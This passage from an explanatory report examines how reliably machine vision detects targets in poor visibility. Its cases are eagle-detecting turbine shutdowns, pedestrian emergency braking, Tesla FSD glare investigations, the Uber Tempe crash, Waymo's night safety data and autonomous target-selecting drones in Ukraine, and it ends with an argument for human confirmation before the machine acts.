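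The developers intended the first neural network to solve the raven problem. It cut false alarms from 15% to 4% of the non-eagle images but more than tripled the share of eagle images missed. The later override reduced missed eagles but increased false alarms, and after a year of changes both error rates were almost back to their starting levels.

The error rates in the first and last rows barely differ, but the share of stop orders that were for eagles fell from 28% to 3%. Part of the fall is due to the base rate. Eagles had become about a third as common among the images, which by Bayes' rule lowers precision per image from 30% to 11%. The rest must have another cause, perhaps that more of the ravens flew close to turbines.

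### The dispute over eagle deaths

Accurate classification saves eagles only if the turbine slows in time. In 2021 McClure and other colleagues reported that eagle deaths at a Wyoming wind farm fell by 82% (uncertainty range 75 to 89%) after IdentiFlight began stopping turbines. They compared deaths before and after the change with those at a neighbouring wind farm without the system. If good and bad years for eagles affect both sites alike, deaths at the neighbouring site can be used to estimate what would have happened without IdentiFlight.

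Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, reject that result. The 2021 paper compared the average of four earlier years with a single later year and ignored the normal variation between years. With only one treated site, the system's effect can't be separated from other changes there. The 82% figure also depends on the assumption that, without the system, the treated site would have changed exactly as its neighbour did, although the size of the neighbour's change depended heavily on the date chosen to divide "before" from "after". The analysis left out 7 of 42 reported deaths without a clear reason. Huso and Dalthorp's corrected estimate is a 50% reduction, with a range from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase.

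By then, McClure, Rolek, Dunn and colleagues had published a second analysis with more data, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (2022). They left out the period when the system was only partly in use, compared turbines of a single model, and estimated the underlying death rate instead of comparing yearly counts. They found an 85% reduction, with a range of 12 to 100%, and a 97% probability that deaths had fallen relative to the neighbouring site.

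The second analysis addresses some of the objections, particularly the one about variation between years, but it still relies on one treated site. Deaths there fell by an estimated 2.85 a year, while deaths at the neighbouring farm rose by 2.26. The neighbouring farm's rise accounts for nearly half of the relative improvement, and it is evidence of a benefit only if deaths at the treated site would have risen similarly without treatment.

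IdentiFlight probably reduced eagle deaths at this wind farm, but the evidence doesn't establish a reduction of more than 80%. Huso and Dalthorp see obvious potential in automatic stopping and ask for several more years of data from several sites. The effect could well differ between sites. Duerr and colleagues report that turbines at this farm could stop in as little as 20 seconds, while those in California took about 60, so the system there would have to recognise an eagle much earlier to save it.

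## Cars that brake and steer in poor visibility

A car that detects a pedestrian on a dark road may have one or two seconds to stop, compared with the 20 to 60 seconds a wind turbine may have to stop for an eagle. Whether a person can correct the car's mistake in that time depends on how much of the driving the car does.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) runs in the background while a person drives. As with SMIRK, the driver can brake if the system misses a pedestrian but can hardly correct a false alarm. Even a miss may go uncorrected, because AEB is meant for moments when the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian.

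In supervised driving, the car steers and brakes by itself, and the person at the wheel has to notice when it is about to make a mistake. They may have several seconds to notice, but they often get no warning. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can send guidance to a car that has stopped and signaled for help, but they can't prevent a collision one second away.

### Pedestrian braking at night

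The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, published the newest test result in a November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Preliminary tests of 2025 models indicate that current automatic emergency braking systems still don't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The press release gives no figures.

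Darkness is a bigger problem for automatic braking at higher speeds. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 25 metres from 45 mph. If the car takes half a second to detect a pedestrian and build up brake pressure, those distances rise to about 13 and 35 metres. At 45 mph, the car therefore has to detect the pedestrian from more than two and a half times as far away, where the person covers about a seventh as many pixels and the same headlights light them about a seventh as strongly.

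The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published more detailed results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The table shows the average share of its speed that each car lost with its low beams on.

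| Car | Light on the crossing | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
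| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' outfits. A human driver quickly recognizes moving strips like these as a person walking. IIHS does not know why the two systems failed. The strips may be so bright that the body between them disappears, or the training images may have included too few people dressed this way.

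The Forester's results show that the task was possible in the same light. It uses two cameras, while the other two cars combine a camera with radar, so having a second kind of sensor did not by itself help. The test included only one two-camera car, so it can't show which design is better.

More light didn't always help. With the dummy in white, the CR-V did worse at 20 lux than at 10, and the CX-5 did slightly worse with each increase in light. Some of these differences could be chance. An average speed reduction of 40% can mean that the car slowed to 15 mph every time, or that it stopped in two runs out of five and did nothing in the other three. High beams, which IIHS tried only with black clothing on an unlit road, raised the CR-V's average reduction from 0 to 40% and the CX-5's from 30 to 68%.

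The CR-V had earlier earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in IIHS's own night-time rating, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. A good score with one outfit is evidently a poor predictor of performance with another, as is usual with distribution shift.

When IIHS introduced the night rating, most systems did poorly even with the standard dummy. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade and more than half earned "basic" or no credit. Automotive Fleet reports that only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided hitting the dummy in both scenarios, at every speed and on both beam settings. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, tested four cars and found their pedestrian braking ineffective at night.

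To estimate how many real crashes pedestrian braking prevents, which track tests can't show, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared vehicles with and without it, using models on which it was optional. Her paper, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, counts pedestrian crashes per year of insurance cover. It also compares a vehicle's pedestrian crashes with crashes that the system can't affect, such as being hit from behind, because those crashes roughly indicate how much and where people drive each version.

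Cicchino analysed about 1,500 police-reported crashes, according to Digital Insurance's *Pedestrian crash avoidance tech works but not in the dark*. Vehicles with a pedestrian crash avoidance system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall and 30% fewer with injuries. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports no difference on unlit roads at night.

People who pay for a safety option may drive more carefully, which could explain their lower crash rate. But careful drivers should also have fewer crashes on dark roads, and these buyers didn't, so it is more likely that the system caused the improvement elsewhere. The lack of a difference at night also means that the 27% reduction can't be applied to deaths, because about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark.

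The study covers older cars, and automakers have worked on night performance since IIHS began rating it. Crash data may now show some benefit, but in January 2025 IIHS still described the effect on dark roads as negligible.

### The US rule on emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, would make night-time performance a legal requirement for new cars and light trucks. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) list its main provisions in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A vehicle must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In the dark, it must pass the pedestrian tests on both low beams and high beams.

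Two other tests check for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can return a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds more than about 0.25 g of braking. A car that brakes at every metal plate would fail, but the tests can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly. A car that did so every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass both tests, though it would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger.

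Carmakers object mainly to the 62 mph requirement. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued over the rule in January 2025 and calls it practically impossible to meet with available technology. The group also says the rule would make braking unpredictable and erratic, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, Boursorama's French version of a Reuters report.

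The claim is self-interested but has some basis. At 62 mph, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 1.7 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. A driver who intends to change lanes may not have started to steer by then. If the system waits to detect steering, it will sometimes brake too late, but braking sooner means sometimes braking for a driver who would have avoided the collision anyway.

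NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.8 to $7.3 billion. In November 2024, after petitions from carmakers, it kept the rule largely unchanged but corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

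On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking requirement by two years. Large carmakers would have until September 2031 instead of September 2029, and small ones until September 2032. The old dates stand until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the headline of its press release calls the change an extension. The public has 60 days from publication to comment. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group also found it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

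Buyers will also wait longer for official test results, because NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian braking to its safety ratings from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, according to the Federal Register (2025).

### Braking for nothing

Public evidence on unneeded braking consists mostly of complaints. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle ahead, sometimes coming to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in late November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. Other truck drivers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend set off false braking.

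NHTSA opened a larger investigation, into Tesla, in February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking in a group of about 416,000 cars. If those cars averaged 7,500 miles each in that time, which is a guess, there was one complaint for roughly every 9 million miles. The braking was probably much more frequent than the complaints, because some owners said it happened repeatedly in a single drive, and most drivers who experience it never write to a regulator. If one event in 1,000 led to a complaint, the cars braked without cause about once every 9,000 miles.

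Complaint counts can also overstate false braking. News reports prompt people to complain about events they would otherwise have ignored, and a driver who didn't notice a real hazard may report a correct stop as a false one. To calculate an error rate, somebody would have to count the braking events in the cars' records, check on video whether each was justified, and divide the number of false ones by the miles driven. Carmakers can do this, at least for a sample of cars, but they rarely publish the results. NHTSA's proposal of November 2026 asks the public and industry for data on false braking and its risks.

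Figures on false braking would mean little without the corresponding misses, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for both. Its July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, covers every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility. For each change, the agency asks for the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and a description of any increase in misses.

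### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads using only cameras, while the driver has to watch and be ready to take over. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether the software detects when its cameras no longer give a clear enough view, and whether it warns the driver in time.

On 28 November 2023 a Tesla Model Y running FSD hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported this and three other crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (ABC News, *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*). The investigation initially covered 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA expanded it to an estimated 3,203,754 cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is required before NHTSA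 can seek a recall.

Two notices of that date, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), contain the findings so far. NHTSA counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and is examining six more incidents. When Tesla began to remove radar in 2021, it built a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras are impaired. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

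When glare hides a stopped car, the detector can miss it without giving any warning. Recognising glare is therefore a separate classification task, with its own training images, threshold, misses and false alarms. If the glare classifier also fails, the car continues without slowing down and the display shows the driver no sign of a problem.

Even a correct warning can come too late for the driver to stop. Suppose a car travelling at 60 mph meets glare 100 metres before a stationary truck. It needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking, which leaves 55 metres, or about two seconds, for the software to recognise the glare, the alert to appear and the driver to respond. An attentive driver could easily take a second and a half to respond. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long each stage up to the alert takes, and how much time passes between an alert and FSD switching itself off.

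Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the Arizona death to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though "affected" need not mean prevented. The update apparently wouldn't have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned that the updated version also failed to detect impaired cameras or warn drivers properly.

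Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The term seems to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. This could preserve detail in very bright parts of an image, except where the sensor has saturated, but it would help little in fog or dust.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the test results behind this claim and discloses some of what it had already learned. Tesla had given it an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras alone. In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the studies behind that decision. Tesla could have a defensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but the change also makes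 a real warning easier to miss.

Tesla generally says that FSD can't drive the car by itself and that drivers must always be ready to intervene. In its letter, NHTSA contrasts this with the company's advertising. It cites 15 public statements, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they had to intervene.

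The investigation covers less than its title suggests. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't overcome itself, and says in a footnote that wipers and headlights may overcome ordinary rain and darkness. The investigation might therefore exclude a case where the cameras miss a pedestrian on a dark, dry road while the headlights are working.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the count may be too low. NHTSA has asked for the miles driven each month with FSD on and off, but a rate for fog or glare would also require the miles driven in those conditions. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and neither the company nor NHTSA appears to have made them public.

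In a more recent crash, the driver may not have been supervising the car at all. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that nobody has confirmed this from the car's data, and there is no evidence yet that the cameras were impaired.

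### Uber's one-second delay

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, remains the most fully documented case of an automated car that detected a pedestrian at night and still hit her. Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman and losing the record of her movement, so it recognized that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms.

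According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, after the delay the car would brake as hard as it was permitted to if that could still avoid the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, leaving the rest to the operator. With 0.2 seconds left, a collision was unavoidable, so the car sounded the alert and slowed gently. It hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Immediate braking would probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much less severe. The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was roughly 23 metres away when the delay began. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car at 8 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been under 10 metres per second (about 21 mph). The delay made sense as a guard against false alarms, but it was disastrous when the hazard was real. Uber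 was in effect relying on the operator to catch what the system missed, and it had recently reduced the crew from two people to one.

The car, a Volvo, also had factory-installed emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results suggest that the sensors of 2018 could have prevented this death, though Volvo was testing its own product. They cover only one system and one crossing, so they don't contradict the IIHS finding that such systems made no difference on unlit roads.

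Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to brake as hard as permitted even when it can't avoid a collision completely.

### Driverless cars at night

Waymo publishes the most safety data of any driverless-car company and has driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million of those miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. That figure combines day and night driving. A good deal of it is at night, because people take taxis home in the evening, but mostly on lit city streets in places with little fog or snow.

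A combined figure can show an improvement even when there is none at night, as the 27% for emergency braking did. In an invented example, human drivers injure one pedestrian per million miles by day and four per million at night, so they injure 16 over 8 million miles by day and 2 million at night. A driverless fleet that covered the same miles and injured nobody by day and eight people at night would halve the total, but it would be no safer than human drivers at night. Nothing suggests that Waymo's record looks like this, but a smaller difference of the same kind could exist without showing in the published totals.

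Companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and the agency's public files include the lighting and weather for many of them. But no company appears to publish how many miles its driverless cars travel in darkness, rain or fog, or how often they pull over or stay in the depot because of the weather. Without the mileage, outsiders can't calculate a fleet's crash rate at night.

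In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding compared about 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary ones. They concluded that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Changing light and a low sun are a plausible cause, but the cars' driving hours could also explain the result, because the study did not measure crashes per mile. If automated cars did a larger share of their driving at dawn or dusk than ordinary cars did, a larger share of their crashes would happen then, even if each mile was no more dangerous.

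Even complete data would not settle the question for deaths soon, because drivers in the United States kill a pedestrian only about once every 440 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles without killing one to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Human drivers' rate is several times higher at night, so fewer night miles would be enough, but Waymo would still need hundreds of millions. Injuries are far more common, so outsiders could probably already use them to estimate how much safer or more dangerous Waymo's cars are after dark if they had its mileage broken down by lighting and weather.

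## Weapons that select targets by camera

An army that launches a camera-guided drone without a radio link may never learn what the drone flew past before it struck. Waymo, by contrast, knows how many miles its cars drive in the dark, although it doesn't publish the number. Most of what the public knows about the reliability of these drones comes from journalists, governments at war and the companies that sell them.

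### Holding a lock or choosing the target

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes two ways that camera-guided drones divide the work between operator and software. Usually, an operator finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone for the last seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Russia and Ukraine both use this method routinely. The software has to follow the object from frame to frame, and it can lose the object or drift onto a neighbouring one, but it doesn't identify the object.

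In the other arrangement, operators send the drone to an area without marking a target, and the software picks one that fits a category it has learned. The software can make all the same kinds of errors as a cat trap.

A good record of tracking targets that a person has picked is weak evidence that software can pick targets well itself. Suppose, using invented rates, that a program accepts 90% of the real targets it examines and wrongly accepts 1% of everything else. On a test range where one object in five is a target, about 96% of the objects it accepts are real targets. On a road where one vehicle in 200 is military, only about 31% are. If a person has already picked the right vehicle, the 1% rate of false targets hardly matters.

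The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law claims that the target-lock add-on it sells for drones raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times. The claim concerns holding a lock on a target. A fivefold rise is possible only if no more than 20% of drones hit their targets without the add-on. Much of the gain could also come from drones that would otherwise fail when jamming cuts their link, rather than from object recognition.

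### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front line. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, according to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts he cites. The drone crashed into a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Hindustan Times adds that the wall belonged to an apartment building and that people were sheltering nearby.

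The evidence that software chose the target is good but indirect. About six drones flew together, and none transmitted radio signals. They carried cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator. A drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route, but according to the investigation, such a drone wouldn't need the computer that investigators found on board. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian translation, includes the investigation's passage about the programmed-route objection.

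That answer is weaker than it looks, because the computer also held terrain images for navigation, and a drone flying to a fixed point might carry a computer just for that. The code is better evidence, because Ukrainian officials say the computer was not encrypted and they could read which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

These officials belong to one side in the war, but reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and the computer's manufacturer confirmed what their photographs showed. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

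News reports that the drone "missed" mean that it didn't hit its probable target. The action failed, as in SMIRK's two collisions after it had braked on time, but that doesn't show whether the detector worked. The software may have found the tanks and then failed to steer around a building, or it may not have found them yet. It could also have mistaken something on the building's wall for a tank, but nobody has reported evidence of that.

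An error rate can't be calculated from the strike either, because the number of such flights isn't public. Ukrainian officials say only that Russia has been testing these drones over the city since May, and that some exploded while others came down intact.

More accurate software would not have made this attack safe for civilians, because people chose the petrol station as the target, and a drone that worked perfectly would probably have blown up propane tanks in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the Russian tests have aimed at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres.

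### Ukraine's claims

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. According to Digital Trends, Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had used a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea and that no civilians had died. The published accounts don't include the number of attacks. Even if there were ten and none killed civilians, the true rate of attacks that do could still be as high as about one in four. Ukraine also probably couldn't check thoroughly for civilian deaths in territory it doesn't control.

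*Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test two years earlier. The article qualifies the claim with "if true". Even if it is true, one such test can't show how often the drones would have chosen the wrong target.

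Weapons analysts told the BBC in May 2026 that Ukraine's Hornet drones, once launched towards an area, can identify and track targets on their own (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The analysts said the technology improves accuracy but gave no figures for hits or errors.

The main official figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026), which reports a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since January and says that a human still decides whether to strike. That could be true even of the Hornet if deciding to launch counts as deciding to strike, so it isn't clear whether the figure covers only strikes on targets that a person chose.

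A rise in successes doesn't show that the drones became more reliable unless the number of attempts is also known. If Ukraine went from 100 hits in 200 launches to 1,000 hits in 4,000, hits would have risen tenfold while the success rate fell from 50% to 25%. The ministry also says that its forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, so an overall success rate might not describe any one of them well.

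### The September test

The same statement describes a test of drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

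The published result gives only a rough range for the hit rate. The six successful companies scored at least 12 hits in total, and all seven companies flew at most 21 times, so between about 57% and 90% of flights ended in a hit. For a single company, two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true hit rate from 9% to 99%. A system with a true hit rate of 50% would have a 50% chance of passing this test.

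It is also unclear what the drones had to do by themselves. LB.ua (2026) reports that Brave1, the Ukrainian defence-innovation cluster that ran the test with the ministry, said the drone had to acquire the vehicle "independently" and that the pilot let go of the controls at that moment. The software may have searched for the vehicle, or the pilot may have flown the drone until the vehicle was in plain view.

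The ministry does not mention any other vehicles on the course, the weather or the time of day. If the armoured vehicle was the only one there, a drone could not have hit the wrong one, so the test would measure how well the drones stayed locked on a moving vehicle and reached it, but not how well they distinguish an army vehicle from a farmer's truck.

### The Swedish demonstration over snow

TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026 in which software chose a small drone's target. The drone flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits of the mission, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection to the drone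 but didn't intervene.

The flight was part of a programme by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and the start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the AI. Most of the public account comes from Scaleout. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which draws on the company's video, reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. Like these times, the company's figures for a flight in snow at −18 °C measure speed rather than error rate.

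The drone found "all" potential threats, according to *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ*, a Ukrainian news report by РБК-Україна. That would be a recall of 100%, but the report doesn't give the number of threats. If there were four, finding all of them would be compatible with a true recall as low as 40%. The accounts also don't mention any civilian vehicles on the range, so we can't tell from them whether the software would have targeted one.

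BAE Systems Bofors' release about the event does not mention the strike, as TechRadar points out. It describes three days with about 20 start-ups and technology companies, and a panel with the Swedish defence minister. The release therefore can't be used to check Scaleout's account. The omission doesn't suggest that anything went wrong, since a company may have good reasons not to advertise a weapon that picks its own target.

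Also in January, the drone software company Auterion (2026) announced that three of its drones, commanded by one operator, had destroyed three targets at a US military range. Three hits in three attempts are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 29%. The announcement is mainly about how many drones one person can command, not how well the drones recognise targets.

### Project Maven's figures from 2024

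The best-known accuracy figures for military image software are for Project Maven, the US military's main effort to adopt AI for war, which began in 2017 and sorts through more images and other data than people could check unaided. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and 30% of the time in snow, the worst condition. York (2024), in *NYT*, credits these figures to Bloomberg.

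York's article doesn't define "correctly". If the figures are recall, the soldiers missed 16 tanks in 100 and the software missed 40, or 70 in snow. The figures are probably not the share of right answers to a yes-or-no question, because the software scored only 30% in snow, and guessing would score 50% with equal numbers of tanks and other objects. There is no figure for false alarms, so a machine that acted on Maven's detections might have hit few wrong objects or many.

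The article also gives no score for soldiers in snow, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether the software did badly because snow covered the tanks or because it had trained on too few snowy images. If snow covered the tanks, people might have done badly too, and no amount of training would have recovered the hidden detail. Adding snowy images would have helped only if the software had trained on too few.

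Maven's figures are more than two years old, so they shouldn't be used to judge the software that armies use now. Kramer's article states, without giving a measurement, that self-targeting drones hunt for objects with greater precision than a human pilot can provide. In Maven's figures, by contrast, people were better than the software at recognising tanks, although a drone might well recognise objects less reliably than a pilot and still steer more accurately.

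### Why error rates in war are hard to know

A Felixer keeps photographs of the animals it leaves alone, but a drone that explodes usually destroys its record, and without a radio link its operators never receive its images. Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film a strike, according to Antena 3. The footage may show what the attack drone hit, but not how many tractors and ambulances its software examined and rejected or how many tanks it overlooked, so nobody can calculate specificity or recall from it.

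Wreckage is a skewed sample because investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode. In Zaporizhzhia, they could also read the data on the drone's computer. If the data had been encrypted, they probably couldn't have seen the best evidence that software chose the target.

Someone must also establish what the drone hit. At the Wyoming wind farm, raptor biologists identified the birds from photographs. After a strike on a truck behind the front line, photographs may not show what the truck was carrying. The side that fired usually can't examine it, and the side that lost it has its own reasons for calling it civilian or military.

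Public incident records don't make up for this. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary stating that the drone "struck a gas station". Kramer reports that it hit a wall before reaching the station, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also places the explosion near the station, so a researcher who relied on the OECD entry would count a failed attack as a hit.

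Armies have a sound reason to keep their own figures secret. An opponent could use a number like Maven's 30% in snow to decide when to move its tanks. Governments and companies also have reasons to publish successes and withhold failures. Outsiders cannot demand such figures from an army at war the way NHTSA can demand counts of false braking from Tesla.

Published footage is a poor guide to how often a drone succeeds. If a drone succeeds in 20% of its flights and the manufacturer films five, there is a 67% chance that at least one film shows a success, and the public is likely to see that film.

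A success rate that was accurate in spring may also be wrong by autumn, because the opponent is trying to lower it. Soldiers can cover or repaint their vehicles, or put out decoys, and they will do more of whatever works. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that the Hornet's software had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Some of that footage becomes out of date when the equipment's appearance changes.

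### What a test report would need

A government could measure much of this on a test range. A useful report would cover every flight, including aborted ones, and state whether a person or the software chose the target. It would record separately whether the software detected the target, classified it correctly and tracked it, and whether the drone hit it. For each failure, it would also record where the drone came down, since three people died in Zaporizhzhia because of where a drone ended up.

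The range would need many more non-targets than targets, including civilian trucks about the same size as the military ones. Some flights should have no target at all, because software searching for a target is most dangerous when no valid one is present. People independent of the developer should place the objects and score the results, using a definition of "correct" they fixed beforehand. Results for darkness, fog and snow should appear separately, since a good average could hide a drop in performance like Maven's.

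To confirm with 95% confidence that software wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, testers need about 300 encounters with civilian vehicles without an error. Confirming this separately for each of four kinds of weather and light takes about 1,200.

Even a 1% limit would be far too loose for the road where one vehicle in 200 is military, because about seven in ten of the vehicles the software accepted as targets would be civilian. For 99% of accepted vehicles to be military, the software could wrongly accept no more than about one civilian vehicle in 22,000. Confirming that rate would take about 66,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without an error. Testers could not stage that many, so they would have to replay recorded video of civilian traffic, and the result would hold only for traffic and weather like those in the recordings.

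## Whether a human should confirm before the machine acts

Nobody has shown by testing that a weapon almost never picks a civilian vehicle, so an obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each target before the strike. People propose the same safeguard for traps and security cameras. The argument for it has three premises:

1. In poor visibility, the machine acts wrongly too often for the harm at stake.
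2. A person checking the detections would reject many of the wrong ones.
3. The person's delay and mistakes would cost less than those rejections save.

A short formula connects them. Let w be the share of detections that are wrong, d the share of wrong detections that the person rejects, and s the share of right detections lost because the person rejects them or answers too late. If a wrong action costs 1 and a missed target costs λ, as in the rule for setting a threshold, then confirmation is worthwhile when

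w × d > (1 − w) × s × λ

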